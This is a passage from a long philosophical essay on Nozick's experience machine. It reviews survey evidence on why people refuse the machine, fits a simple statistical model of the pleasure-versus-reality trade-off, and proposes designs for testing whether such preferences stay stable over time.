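De Brigard's reversal reduces distrust of the technology, because the machine has apparently worked for the reader's whole life. This also makes refusals to enter hard to compare with decisions to leave, since part of the fall from 84% to 54% may come from greater trust in the machine rather than a preference for the familiar. But the story also gives the reader a new reason for suspicion, because the machine's operators have just admitted to connecting the wrong person.

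### Changing several things at once

Weijers's most thorough attempt to remove these reasons was a survey in August 2012. He handed out seven scenarios to four first-year classes on a single day, and each student answered only one. Because the groups came from the same classes and followed the same procedure, they can be compared with each other better than De Brigard's students can be compared with anyone else's.

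Four of the scenarios form a sequence. The first is Nozick's machine, which 16% of students would enter. In the second, which removes several irrelevant factors, students still choose for themselves. In the third, they judge what would be best for a stranger. In the fourth, the stranger, Boris, has just learned that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without ever noticing the switches, so neither option is more familiar to him. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine, and nearly all his least enjoyable ones in reality. About 55% of students said that Boris should choose the machine.

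Rowland gives 82 respondents for this last group, while Weijers's own notes give 77. The correct number is 77, because Rowland reports a result of 54.5%, which is 42 out of 77, and no whole number of people out of 82 gives that percentage. With 77 respondents, the 95% interval runs from about 43% to 65%, so the survey does not show that a majority of such students would choose the machine for Boris.

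The sizes of the steps are also uncertain. In talks, Weijers has put them at 16 percentage points for removing irrelevant factors, 12 for choosing on behalf of a stranger and 12 for balancing the stranger's past. These don't all come from the 2012 survey. The last figure matches an earlier run in 2011, in which 60% of 124 students chose the machine for a stranger with a balanced past and 48% of 93 chose it for an ordinary stranger. If the balanced past made no difference, a gap at least that large in the expected direction would occur about 5% of the time. For what appears to be the same comparison in 2012, that probability is 46%, which implies a gap of only about two points with groups of about 77.

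The wording also changed between the two runs. The 2011 students read that they had made autonomous decisions when they tried the machine, while the 2012 students read only that it had *felt* as though they did. That may explain some of the difference, but the result still fits poorly with the usual explanation based on status quo bias. The step designed to balance the familiar against the unfamiliar had a modest effect in 2011 and hardly any in 2012. Most of the rise in 2012 had already appeared when students chose for an ordinary stranger.

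Choosing for a stranger might make people more detached, as Weijers intended, but their answers might also reflect what they would advise others to do rather than what they want for themselves. A woman may give up comfort to finish a difficult book and still advise a stranger to take the comfortable option, because she doesn't know whether he cares about books. Her advice may be better evidence for a philosopher studying well-being, but it is worse evidence about what she wants, so a psychologist shouldn't use the 55% as a corrected estimate of how many people would enter a machine themselves.

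Even so, 35 of the 77 students chose reality for Boris, although he had no special attachment to it and had mostly been less happy there. Familiarity cannot easily explain their answers. Rowland points out that those who chose the machine may also have valued reality, but valued the extra pleasure more. In his own survey, more than 90% chose reality once the pleasure was equal. Weijers concluded from the 2012 results that the Boris scenario gives no strong evidence for or against the view that only experiences matter to well-being.

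### Whether attachment is a bias or a goal

In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) still argues that the machine shows little about the value of reality. He attributes refusals to status quo bias and risk aversion, and cites the reversed scenario as support. The best argument for his position is that status quo bias, which is well documented, helps explain both why people refuse to enter and why many refuse to leave, while a desire for reality explains only the refusals to enter. The Monaco result supports him further, because half the students chose to stay even when leaving offered both reality and riches.

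He also points to virtual worlds such as Second Life, where users meet through animated characters and find meaning and fulfilment in simulated experiences. This is weaker support, because people in Second Life know where they are, can log off, and talk to other real people. Their friendships can be as real as friendships by letter. *contact with reality*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, points out that being plugged into a machine doesn't determine how much contact with reality a person has, and Nozick's user lacks the kinds of contact that Second Life preserves.

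The best argument on the other side is that people's attachment to their present lives is an attachment to particular people, and that perfect imitations would not satisfy it. The students who kept their mugs presumably would not have minded if someone had secretly swapped each mug for an identical one, but most people would mind if someone secretly swapped their children, even for children who seemed the same and behaved slightly better. If so, the attachment would be a non-sensory goal, and Nozick's machine would frustrate it by replacing those people with simulations.

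Weijers called a preference like this irrational because the family in the machine would seem the same or better. This assumes that only the experience of a family is worth having, which is the point in dispute. Besides, people can have irrational desires, so a desire for one's real children would count against psychological hedonism even if nobody could justify it.

The argument does not apply to every attachment. Some people who refuse may only dislike change, as with the mugs, and would feel the same about moving to a new town. The reversed scenario is even harder to interpret, because the family there was part of the simulation. A student who stays may want the experience of her family to continue, or she may feel loyal to them and be unable to treat them as unreal a minute after learning that they are simulated. De Brigard asked whether people would stay, and students with either motive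 would give the same answer.

A better experiment would offer people a swap within reality. Researchers could ask one group whether they would accept an undetectable replacement for a close friend in return for a much better life, with no memory of having agreed. They could ask a separate group about replacing a house or a job on the same terms. General reluctance to change would produce refusals in both groups. If people refused far more often to replace the friend, but said they would accept the friend moving away for the same reward, it would be hard to describe what they want as an experience.

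Until someone runs such a study, the reversed scenarios are stronger evidence against a general love of reality than against non-sensory goals. The 84% includes people who were protecting a familiar life, so researchers can't assume that all of them wanted contact with reality for its own sake. But many may have been protecting a marriage or a friendship, and wanting a real marriage to continue is a desire about the world.

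### A checklist for rewording the question

Each change of wording below reduces one reason for refusing, at some cost.

| Reason for refusing | How it shows in answers | Wording that reduces it | What the new wording introduces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment to one's present life | "I'm happy with the life I have" | Start the reader inside the machine | Familiarity now favours the machine |
| Attachment to one's present life | The same | Ask about a stranger who has lived half his life in each | People give advice, which may differ from what they want for themselves |
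| Loss of relationships | "I'd miss my family" | Put family and friends in machines of their own | Reality becomes lonely, and the machine looks widely trusted |
| Loss of relationships | The same | Start the reader inside, and recreate everyone outside | Reality costs nothing, so a very weak preference is enough |
| Duties to others | "I have responsibilities" | Tell people to ignore the effects on others | Some cannot comply, and the question narrows to self-interest |
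| Distrust of the machine | "It might break down" | Say that it works perfectly and that the reader has tried it | The reader is told how much better it felt, which adds weight to pleasure |
| Fear of ceasing to exist | "It wouldn't be me in there" | Say that the user remains the same person | Some will find this hard to square with the extraordinary experiences on offer |

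## Measuring how strong the preference is, and what it is for

Even a survey that removed every other reason for refusing would not show how much people care about reality. Rowland gives the example of someone who is alone, in constant pain and achieving nothing, with no way to escape that life in the real world. She could enter a machine and still think contact with reality is good for her.

Rowland calls the general view "pleasure-weighted non-hedonism". People who hold it think that reality is good for them in itself but that pleasure is a greater good, so a very pleasant life in a machine can be better than a real life with far less pleasure. Rowland finds support for it in the gap between De Brigard's prison and Monaco results, but a desire for pleasure alone would also produce a gap. To find out whether reality matters to people at all, researchers need to compare two equally pleasant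 lives.

### Two lives with the same experiences

Philosophers had made such comparisons before anyone ran a survey. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Roger Crisp (2006) described a rich and pleasant life in which a person writes a great novel, makes important scientific discoveries, and is brave, witty and loving. A second person has the same experiences inside a machine. Most people seem to think that the first life is better, but hedonists have to rate the two equally. In *Hedonism, the Experience Machine, and Virtual Reality*, Crisp notes that for hedonists, pleasure is good only because it is pleasant. If that is right, it can't matter whether someone who enjoys writing a novel is really writing one.

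In *How to Use the Experience Machine*, Lin (2015) uses this kind of comparison to argue against hedonism about well-being. The argument is that a real life contains more welfare than a machine life with the same experiences, but hedonism implies otherwise, so hedonism is false. Nobody has to switch lives in the comparison, so a preference for keeping one's current life cannot affect the answer. Lin thinks the argument gives people some reason to reject hedonism but does not decisively rule it out.

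Lin deliberately avoids any claim about what people want or would choose. This helps in a debate about welfare, but it makes the comparison less useful for finding out what people prefer.

Shelly Kagan's 1994 example of the deceived businessman has the same structure but no machine. In the version that Weijers and Nicholls retell, two men die believing that they had loving families, successful businesses and the respect of their communities. One was right, but the other's wife was having an affair, his children and neighbours were using him, and his partner was stealing from a business that would soon go bankrupt. The deceived man lived among real people all his life, so anyone who thinks his life went worse must be responding to something more specific than whether his world was real or simulated.

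Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer (2014) argued that moral judgements distort Crisp's comparison. The novelist and scientist contributes something to the world, while the person in the machine contributes nothing, so people may admire the first life more without thinking it better for the person who lives it. The objection is fair if the question is about welfare, but the wish to have really helped others is still a non-sensory goal.

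### Rowland's survey

Rowland gave 81 online workers a version of Weijers's story in which Boris knows he will be equally happy whether he chooses life in the machine or in reality. In this version, half of his best experiences happened in the machine and half in reality. Rowland also stated that the machine would not break and that Boris would die unless he actively chose one of the two lives, which ruled out doing nothing. When asked which life was best for Boris himself, 73 of the 81 (90%) chose the real one.

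Seven of the eight people who chose the machine gave explanations suggesting that they had ticked the wrong box, or that they thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant. Without those seven, 73 of 74 chose reality. But excluding them is fair only after applying the same check to those who chose reality, some of whom may also have ticked the wrong box or may have distrusted the machine.

The survey had no box for "it makes no difference", the answer a consistent hedonist would want to give. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this mistake severely undermines the study. Rowland replied that respondents had explained their choices, and only one of the 73 who chose reality said that either life would do. Most of the others wrote that reality mattered in itself. Rowland added that people who saw no difference should have ticked the two boxes about equally often.

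The argument about equal ticking does not depend on what people wrote. Suppose all eight people who chose the machine were indifferent and picked at random. About eight other indifferent people would then have picked reality, leaving about 65 of the 81 (80%) who preferred it. Even on this unfavourable reading, a large majority prefer reality. But indifferent people may not pick at random. They may choose "the real life" because it sounds more respectable, and people can invent a reason for a choice after making it. A third box for indifferent people would have been a better safeguard than either reply.

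### A preference that costs nothing

Weijers and Nicholls argue that a result like Rowland's would show very little even with a third box, because nobody had to give anything up for reality. They call this the "freebie problem". Suppose two lives each score 7 out of 10 for experience, but one scores 9 for contact with reality and the other 1. A person who is almost certain that only experience matters should still pick the life with more reality, in case she is wrong.

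They show that the same method could be used against other theories of value. On one such theory, a life goes well only if people get what they want. If people get what they want equally often in two lives, but one life is happy and the other is miserable, even a firm believer in the theory ought to choose the happy life in case the theory is wrong. Her choice therefore cannot show that the theory is false.

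Suppose a woman is 95% confident that only pleasure is good for her. She gives the remaining 5% to a theory on which pleasure is also good, but living in reality is worth as much as 20 extra units of pleasure. Contact with reality is then worth one unit to her on average, since 5% of 20 is 1, and she should give up no more than that to insure against being wrong about pleasure. She would choose the real life if the pleasure were equal, but she would enter a machine that offered two units more. For this reason, Weijers and Nicholls want people to choose between a substantial amount of pleasure and contact with reality. Nozick's original thought experiment already involves such a choice, so it does not have the freebie problem, though it may have others.

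The objection is weaker against the psychological claim. The woman in the example takes out insurance because she wants what is good for her, even if that turns out to be something she could never experience. A person who ultimately wanted only pleasure would have no reason to do this. So anyone who sincerely *wants* the real life when both lives are equally pleasant wants something besides pleasure, though perhaps only weakly.

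Two gaps remain. Rowland asked respondents what was best for Boris, which they could judge without wanting anything for themselves. And a preference that appears only when people give up nothing for it may only decide between otherwise equal options, in which case it would fail the test of strength.

Weijers and Nicholls suggest a survey that would measure strength better. It would describe one person who has spent his whole life in a perfect machine and had very good experiences, and another who has lived in reality and had slightly good ones. Respondents would rate each life from 1 to 10, so they could call the lives equal or show how far apart they are. Weijers and Nicholls propose that it is reasonable to believe hedonism is false unless the vast majority rate the machine life higher. By that standard, Weijers's 2012 survey would count against hedonism, since only about 55% chose the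 much more pleasant machine for Boris, although Weijers himself drew no such conclusion.

### A simple model of the trade-off

The surveys can be put on a common scale with a simple model. Let *w* be the weight that a person gives to contact with reality, and let *d* be the extra pleasure that the machine offers. Let *s* be the pull of her present life, together with distrust of the machine and any other reason for staying where she is. A person in the real world refuses the machine if

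w + s > d

People differ in how much they care about reality. Suppose that *w* follows a bell curve (a normal distribution) with mean *m* and standard deviation 1, so that one unit on the scale is a typical difference between a person and the average. Suppose also that *s* and *d* are the same for everyone who answers a given question. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, then

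share who refuse = Φ(m + s − d)

Three surveys are enough to find the three unknown numbers.

- In Rowland's survey, the two lives are equally pleasant and Boris is no more attached to one than to the other, so *d* and *s* are both zero. Since 90% chose reality, Φ(m) = 0.90, and *m* is 1.282.
- In Weijers's version, *s* is still zero but the machine is much more pleasant. There 45.5% chose reality, so m − d = −0.113, and *d* is 1.395.
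- Of the students who read about Nozick's own machine, 84% refused. If that machine offers the same extra pleasure, m + s − d = 0.994, and *s* is 1.107.

The average person's wish for contact with reality (*m*, about 1.28) is slightly weaker than the attraction of the machine (*d*, about 1.40), which is why a bare majority chose the machine for Boris. People's attachment to their present lives and their other reasons for staying put (together *s*, about 1.11) are nearly as strong as the wish for reality. On these numbers, the high refusal rate for Nozick's machine depends heavily on both the wish for reality and the reasons for staying put.

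Three adjustable numbers can fit three survey results even if the model is bad, so the model should be tested on a result that was not used to build it. Take someone who already lives in a machine and could leave for an equally pleasant real life. Her attachment to her present life now favours the machine, so she leaves only if *w* is greater than *s*. The model predicts that Φ(1.282 − 1.107), or about 57%, of people in her position would leave. When De Brigard told 24 students nothing about the life outside, 13 of them (54%) chose to leave, compared with the model's prediction of about 14.

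The match is encouraging, but other results fit less well. In Smith's story, where people who left had to start a new life, only 29% chose to leave. The pull of the present life would have to be about 1.8 instead of 1.1 to explain that result.

De Brigard's Monaco story is harder to explain. Leaving brought wealth and success as well as reality, so we would expect more than 57% to leave, and about 94% if Monaco offered as much extra pleasure as Nozick's machine. Only 50% of the 24 students chose to leave. Chance could easily explain a shortfall from 57% in a sample that small, but hardly one from 94%. Smith's point about losing one's family may explain the shortfall, or the students may have doubted that wealth would make them much happier.

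Small samples also make the prediction less precise than it looks. The 95% interval for Rowland's 90% runs from about 82% to 95%. If we put those two values into the model and change nothing else, the predicted share who would leave the machine ranges from 42% to 70%. If we exclude the seven people who seem to have misunderstood Rowland's question, the prediction rises to 87%, far from De Brigard's 54%, so the close match is partly luck.

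The model also combines different groups and different questions. Rowland surveyed online workers, and Weijers and De Brigard surveyed students in different countries. Boris's advisers judged what was best for a stranger, while De Brigard's students said what they would do themselves. If people care twice as much about reality in their own lives as in a stranger's, the value of *m* from Rowland's survey would be too low for the other scenarios. The estimates are best read as illustrating how the same population can be nearly unanimous in one scenario and evenly divided in another.

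### What people want when they choose reality

So far, *w* has stood for contact with reality as a single thing, but Nozick's machine takes away several: the company of real people, true beliefs about one's life, real achievements, and feelings that fit what is actually happening. People who refuse the machine might want all of these or only one.

In the essay *contact with reality*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates some of the things people might want from reality by asking four questions about any experience machine: whether the user is alone there, how wrong she is about the simulated world, how wrong she is about the world outside it, and whether she knows she is in a machine. Users who knowingly share a simulation with real people could still have friends and understand their situation. Carlsmith thinks the choice between such a world and a solitary delusion matters far more than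 whether things are made of atoms or computer code.

Even a deceived user may be right about many things. Carlsmith takes from David Chalmers the possibility that when she thinks there is milk in the fridge, she may be correctly describing simulated milk in a simulated fridge. He therefore imagines people who are wrong even about their own simulated worlds. For example, a physicist spends many happy years working out the laws of her simulated world, but the machine gives her data that are false even there and stops her noticing the mistakes in her reasoning, so she feels the excitement of discovery without discovering anything.

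Another of his users spends her time alone on a hobby such as carpentry or mathematical puzzles, so there are no simulated people for her to be mistaken about. Researchers could use the two cases to find out what people want. Someone who would accept the puzzle-solver's life but not the physicist's probably cares more about truth and achievement than about company, while someone who found both equally bad might care mainly about being with other people.

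Carlsmith would leave a machine that kept him deluded and alone for a somewhat less pleasant real life. But he would hesitate if reality left him listless and exhausted, because he also wants his experience to be vivid. He says he wrote the scenario to bring out the appeal of the real world, so readers' reactions to it would not be a neutral measure of the preference. His own answer is still a useful example of a preference for reality that outweighs some loss of pleasure but has limits.

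The best survey evidence about real people comes from Weijers's two online samples, where refusals fell from 58% to 32% when family and friends had their own machines. In the model, that is a drop of 0.67 units, about half of the average weight on reality, which matches Weijers's own estimate. The company of particular people may therefore be a large part of what respondents wanted to protect, though loneliness outside the machine could explain some of the drop.

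The case of Kagan's businessman suggests that company is not enough either. He sees his wife and children every day, but they do not love him. If people want his life to have gone differently, they care about what others really think and feel, which he could not learn from his own experiences.

Hindriks and Douven also replaced the machine with an "experience pill", and the share who accepted rose from 29% to 53%, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The pill changes only how people feel and leaves them in the real world with the same relationships, work and beliefs. A pill is also more familiar than a tank with electrodes, which may explain part of the increase.

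The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the pill does not test the same preference as the machine. In its view, people who refuse the pill are choosing feelings that are appropriate to their situation over feelings that are merely pleasant, and both options keep them in contact with reality. Philosophy Now's *The Experience Machine and Psychiatric Drugs* describes a different view, that people who drink or take other mind-altering substances are already using something like an experience machine. Whether the pill tests the same preference probably depends on what it does. A pill that made the businessman believe that his wife was faithful would work much like the machine, while one that kept him cheerful although he knew about her affair would leave his beliefs true.

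If the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy has described the pill correctly, people could take it and keep their real friends and true beliefs, yet 47% refused. That makes the 71% who refused the machine weaker evidence of a wish for either. Some people may have refused the pill because they worried about addiction or disapproved of drugs. Others may have wanted their happiness to be about something, as a parent may want to be glad because her daughter has recovered and not because of a chemical. The same motives could account for many refusals of the machine. The parent's wish would still be a non-sensory goal, because it is satisfied only if her daughter really is well, but a fear of side effects would not be.

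In what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the first study on the subject at a Chinese university, K. Inglis (2021) asked participants about a machine that produces constant bliss, like that of heroin, without simulating a world. Only 5.3% said that a future with every sentient being connected to one would be good and desirable. Nobody in that future is deceived about friends or achievements, so a dislike of deception cannot explain the answers. Some participants may have thought that constant bliss would be boring, and others may have seen the question as a moral one because it concerned every sentient being. The result suggests that people want a world with other people and activities in it, but it is little evidence of what they would choose for themselves.

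The table below lists what each scenario takes away. It could also serve as a plan for an experiment in which different groups lose different things for the same gain in pleasure.

| Scenario | Company of real people | True beliefs about one's life | Real achievement | Feelings that fit the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick's machine | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| A simulation that real people knowingly share | Kept | Kept | Partly kept | Kept |
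| Kagan's deceived businessman | Kept, without their love | Lost | Partly lost | Lost |
| The experience pill | Kept | Kept | Kept | Lost |
| Inglis's pleasure machine | Lost | No illusion, but little to know | Lost | Lost |

### Agreeing that reality matters, and agreeing how much

Two people from a population like Rowland's will agree with a probability of about 0.82 when the machine and reality are equally pleasant. If the machine is as pleasant as it was in Weijers's story about Boris, the probability falls to about 0.50, no better than chance. This can happen without anyone changing their mind about whether reality matters. In the model, the middle half of the population give reality weights between 0.61 and 1.96, so a person at the top of that range would require more than three times as much pleasure to choose the machine as a person at the bottom.

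The bell curve is an assumption, and a very different population could have produced the same two results. Suppose 10% of people give reality no weight, 45% prefer it but would not give up any noticeable pleasure for it, and 45% would refuse even the vastly more pleasant life in the machine. Then 90% would choose reality at equal pleasure, and about 45% would choose it for Weijers's Boris, as in the surveys. But for half of those who chose reality at equal pleasure, it would only have been a tiebreaker.

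Researchers could tell these populations apart by offering a machine that is only slightly more pleasant than reality. With a tenth of the extra pleasure in Weijers's story, about 87% of the bell-curve population would still choose reality, compared with 45% of the divided population. At half the extra pleasure, the figures would be 72% and 45%. A result near the higher figures would mean that most people would give up some pleasure for contact with reality, though the amount varies widely. If the result were near 45%, the agreement in Rowland's survey was mostly about a choice that required giving up nothing.

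## Checking whether the same person keeps the same answer

In the previous section's model, each person had one fixed weight for reality, but a real person's weight may vary. Someone who refuses the machine today might enter it next month, or might enter it today if a researcher phrased the question a little differently.

Stability can mean three things here. A person may give the same answer when the question is reworded but the choice is unchanged. They may give the same answer weeks or months later. And refusing the machine may stay common from one generation to the next. The first two show whether individuals have a lasting preference. The third bears on whether people would keep acquiring that preference as the world changes, which matters if the claim is that they acquire it *reliably*.

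### How a steady majority can hide unsteady people

Suppose researchers put the machine to the same 100 people twice and get these answers.

| | Refuse the second time | Enter the second time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the first time | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Enter the first time | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Refusal is 80% both times, even though 20 people switched answers, including half of those who first chose to enter the machine.

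The other 80 gave the same answer twice, but many would have done so by chance. If people's second answers had nothing to do with their first, 64% would refuse twice (0.8²) and 4% would enter twice (0.2²), so 68% would match. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this. It equals 1 if everyone repeats their answer and 0 if answers match only as often as chance predicts.

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

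Different populations could produce this table. In one, 60 out of 100 people always refuse, and the other 40 have a 50% chance of refusing each time, independently of their earlier answers. In another, about 30 always refuse, 7 or 8 always enter, and the rest have an 80% chance of refusing each time, again independently. The first population has twice as many people who always refuse, but both would be expected to give the same results over two rounds. A third round would help a little, because 5% of the first population would enter all three times, compared with 8% of the second.

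### Different versions of the machine

Guido Löhr (2019), in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, presented several versions of the thought experiment to professional philosophers and to laypeople. The expertise defence is the claim that training makes philosophers' judgements about imaginary cases more reliable than other people's. If so, the philosophers should have answered much more consistently than the laypeople. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which dates the study to 2018, the philosophers were also inconsistent, though slightly less so.

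Löhr also looked at people's reasons. Among those who chose reality, 46% of philosophers and 39% of laypeople gave reasons that broke the story's stipulations or added something to it. One philosopher wrote "I cannot ignore my husband and son", and another wrote that a girlfriend would be sad. These figures do not show that philosophers are worse at following the story, since an 80% chance of detecting a seven-point gap would require about 780 people in each group. Löhr conceded that the method was crude. Löhr counted both kinds of failure together and judged each reply only by whether it looked like one to expect from an expert. The reply about the husband and son does not meet that standard, but such replies still count as evidence of non-sensory goals.

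The inconsistent answers are also hard to interpret because the versions differed in more than wording. In one, people advised a stranger. A reviewer suggested to Löhr that participants might imagine a stranger with little pleasure to look forward to, and Löhr replied that the text describes a typical person who isn't suffering. But a person can advise a stranger to do something she wouldn't choose for herself, so her answers could differ between versions even if her preference stayed the same. Similarly, someone who would neither enter Nozick's machine nor leave De Brigard's need not have changed her mind.

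So Löhr's study is better evidence about expertise than about whether people's preferences are stable. Philosophers may be slightly more consistent because of their training, or because more consistent people are drawn to philosophy. The difference is too small to make the PhilPapers result much more stable than the result of a public survey.

### Order and wording among experts

Studies of moral dilemmas give similar results in more detail. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) found that the order of the scenarios affected philosophers' judgements about as much as other people's. *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, also by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, then tested philosophers under conditions meant to help them resist this effect. It included 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees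 in other subjects.

Participants rated two ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar: diverting it onto a track where it would kill one person, and pushing or dropping someone into its path. The scale ran from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). Diverting the boxcar scored 3.2 on average when people read about it first, and 4.2 when they had just read about pushing or dropping. When diverting came first, 24% rated it the same as pushing, compared with 45% when it came second.

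The philosophers showed about the same order effects as everyone else. Asking people to reflect and making them wait 15 seconds before answering didn't reduce the effects. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who claimed expertise on the problem, or among the 40% who said they already had a stable opinion about it. If someone says she has a settled view of the machine, that would therefore be poor evidence that she does.

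Schwitzgebel and Cushman also varied the wording while keeping the numbers the same. Participants chose between a programme certain to save some of the people at risk and a gamble that might save all or none of them. Among philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the outcomes were described as deaths, compared with 32% when they were described as lives saved. Among non-philosophers, the figures were 83% and 43%.

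Readers may take "200 people will be saved" to mean *at least* 200. If so, the wordings aren't equivalent and the different answers are reasonable. Schwitzgebel and Cushman replied that the effect should then have been just as strong in the second scenario each person read, but answers to that scenario were closer to an even split. The dispute shows that researchers would need to take great care to write two equivalent descriptions of the machine.

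Some of the evidence about experts is more favorable. Horvath and Wiegmann tested moral philosophers and laypeople on five known biases, and wrote in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments (guest post)* on Daily Nous that the question of philosophers' expertise was far from settled. The laypeople's answers changed depending on whether a question asked about people saved or people killed, but the ethicists' answers did not. Still, philosophers may have little opportunity to improve, because nobody finds out whether their answer about the experience machine was right. Maćkiewicz (2023) explains that expertise tends to develop where people get clear and frequent feedback, as chess players and weather forecasters do.

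Most of these experiments compare separate groups, so they don't show how many individuals would change their answers. If 45% of one group and 24% of another give some answer, changing the order might have moved 21 people in every 100, or 40 one way and 19 the other. For this reason, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that such comparisons cannot accurately measure how large framing effects are, and that researchers should also give the different wordings to the same people.

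### The same people, months and years later

At least one study has asked the same people about the experience machine repeatedly. Maćkiewicz's team in Warsaw followed 226 undergraduates in philosophy and cognitive science. It asked them about ten famous thought experiments at the start of each of six semesters and once more after the course, though not everyone answered every time. For the experience machine, students chose between staying in the real world and plugging in, then rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The team counted the rating as positive for reality and negative for the machine, so scores ran from −5 to +5.

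Students preferred reality fairly confidently throughout. The team found no significant change from one semester to the next, no trend over the three and a half years, and no difference between the two subjects. The study also adds students answering in Polish to the evidence that people refuse the machine.

Some other answers changed, so the method could detect change. Philosophy students became less willing to say that the person in a Gettier case has knowledge, and most of the change came in their first semester, when they discussed such cases in class. Their average score fell about 2.3 points relative to the cognitive science students'. As far as the team knew, no undergraduate course covered the experience machine, so teachers repeating the textbook answer can't explain why the students' average on that case stayed steady. For the same reason, the result can't show whether training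 would make their judgement more stable.

The main limitation is that the team analysed average scores. If one student moves from +3 to −3 and another moves the opposite way, the average stays the same. The result rules out a large shift in the group's average but doesn't show how many students changed sides.

Repeated tests of moral dilemmas give some idea of how many people might change their answers. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people about six cases in which killing one person would save five, then asked again six to eight days later. They changed the characters' names to make the stories harder to recognise. The correlation between a person's first and second ratings averaged 0.66, where 1 would mean a perfect match in relative position and 0 no relationship.

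Within about a week, 49% of the ratings changed. Many of these changes were only of degree, but 14% of all ratings crossed the midpoint between "should do it" and "should not do it", and another 11% moved onto or off the midpoint. So about a quarter of the verdicts changed. More than half of the people (54%) crossed the midpoint on at least one of the six dilemmas.

People might have changed their answers for good reasons, after thinking about or discussing the cases. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong checked this in a third round with 241 of the same people. Only 16% said they had changed their mind about any case in this way, and these people accounted for less than a fifth of the changes. People who had changed their verdict on a case once were also more likely to change it again, which looks more like wavering than persuasion. Some of the changes may be measurement error, since people may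 answer online surveys less carefully than they make real decisions.

Helzer and colleagues (2017), in *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?*, tested 122 adults twice and found the same correlation, 0.66, but concluded that moral judgement is robustly consistent. They averaged each person's answers to five dilemmas before comparing the sessions, while Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong compared the answers to each dilemma separately. Averaging usually cancels out some of the random variation in single answers. When Helzer and colleagues combined many judgements from larger samples of 130 and 327 people, they found near-perfect consistency. People may therefore have lasting tendencies that a single question measures badly.

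Suppose that people's leanings towards reality follow a bell curve, that leanings measured a week apart correlate at 0.66, and that 84% refuse the machine each time, the same share as among Weijers's students. By a rough calculation, about 16% of people would change their answer, including roughly half of those who first chose to enter, and kappa would be about 0.4. The invented table is therefore not an extreme case. But wishes about one's own life may be steadier than judgments about strangers and boxcars, and only a retest with the machine could show whether they are.

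### From one generation to the next

PhilPapers first surveyed philosophers in 2009 but didn't ask about the experience machine until 2020, so its 77% refusal rate can't be compared with an earlier figure. For questions that appeared in both surveys, PhilPeople, the site that presents the results, compares the 2009 and 2020 answers of the people targeted in 2009. A future survey could allow the same comparison for the machine. That would show how particular philosophers' answers changed as they aged. Detecting a change between generations would require comparing, say, 20-year-olds now with 20-year-olds in 2046.

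Refusals may also fall as virtual reality becomes familiar. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this possibility and adds that thought experiments may be good evidence only for a particular time and place. People might lose their fear of the technology while caring about reality as much as ever, which would only remove a source of error from the surveys. Or people who grow up with simulated friends and achievements might never come to care whether these are real, which would mean that the preference for reality had itself become less common.

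A comparison like Rowland's, in which the two lives are equally pleasant and the machine is certain to work, could show whether only the fear fades or the wish for reality fades as well. If only the fear fades, fewer people should refuse Nozick's machine, but about 90% should still choose reality in the equal-pleasure comparison. If the wish also fades, that share should fall too. A large fall would suggest that the wish depends on a particular kind of upbringing, even if everyone who has it now keeps it for life.

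### What an adequate test would look like

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues) notes that surveys of moral preferences typically question each participant only once. Most experience machine surveys do the same. A better test would question the same adults, in several countries, at the start, after two weeks and after six months. If as many people changed their answers within two weeks as within six months, they were probably wavering or answering carelessly. If more changed their answers over the longer period, some had probably changed their minds.

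About 600 people should complete all three rounds. If the answers matched the table above, the 95% interval for kappa would run from about 0.28 to 0.47 with 600 people, but from about 0.15 to 0.60 with 100. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong recruited 461 people and had 241 left at the end of the third round. At that dropout rate, researchers would need to start with about 1,150 people, and probably more, because people have longer to drop out over six months.

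The test would need at least two equivalent descriptions of the machine. Each should specify the same lifetime inside, the same pleasure, the same fate for family and friends, and the same starting point in reality. They could differ in names, incidental details and the order of the options. Half the participants should see the same description each time and half a different one, so that researchers can separate the effect of wording from the effect of time. The form of the question should stay fixed, because *Moral preference reversals* (Landy, Lemli and colleagues) found in six studies that people's ranking of two actions could reverse when the method of asking changed.

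Researchers should also ask each person about machines that offer slightly, moderately and vastly more pleasure than her present life. Someone who would enter for 40% more pleasure may waver at 38% but firmly refuse at 5%. People who change their answers only near their own limit have a stable preference with an imprecise cutoff, while those who change their answers at every level may have no settled preference.

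Any cut-off for stability is partly conventional, so researchers should choose it before they begin. A reasonable standard would be that, after six months and a change of description, at least 90% of the original refusers refuse again and kappa is at least 0.6. The 90% condition isn't enough alone, because if 80% of people refuse each time, 80% of the original refusers would refuse again by chance. With a majority of that size, a kappa of 0.6 means that about 13 people in 100 switch. A kappa below 0.2 would fail the test unless nearly everyone refused, in which case the share who refuse every time would be a better guide. For example, if 90 people in 100 refused twice and the other ten switched, five in each direction, kappa would be slightly below zero.

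## Looking at choices whose results people never experience

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from people imagining a choice, which was Smith's complaint about the surveys. Someone could answer "stay in reality" every six months and still enter a working machine if offered one.

People sometimes give something up for a result they will never experience, as when they send money anonymously to a stranger or leave it to grandchildren who are not yet born. Someone who cared only about her own experiences would have no reason to do this, apart from whatever she felt while choosing.

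### The child's books and the donor's glow

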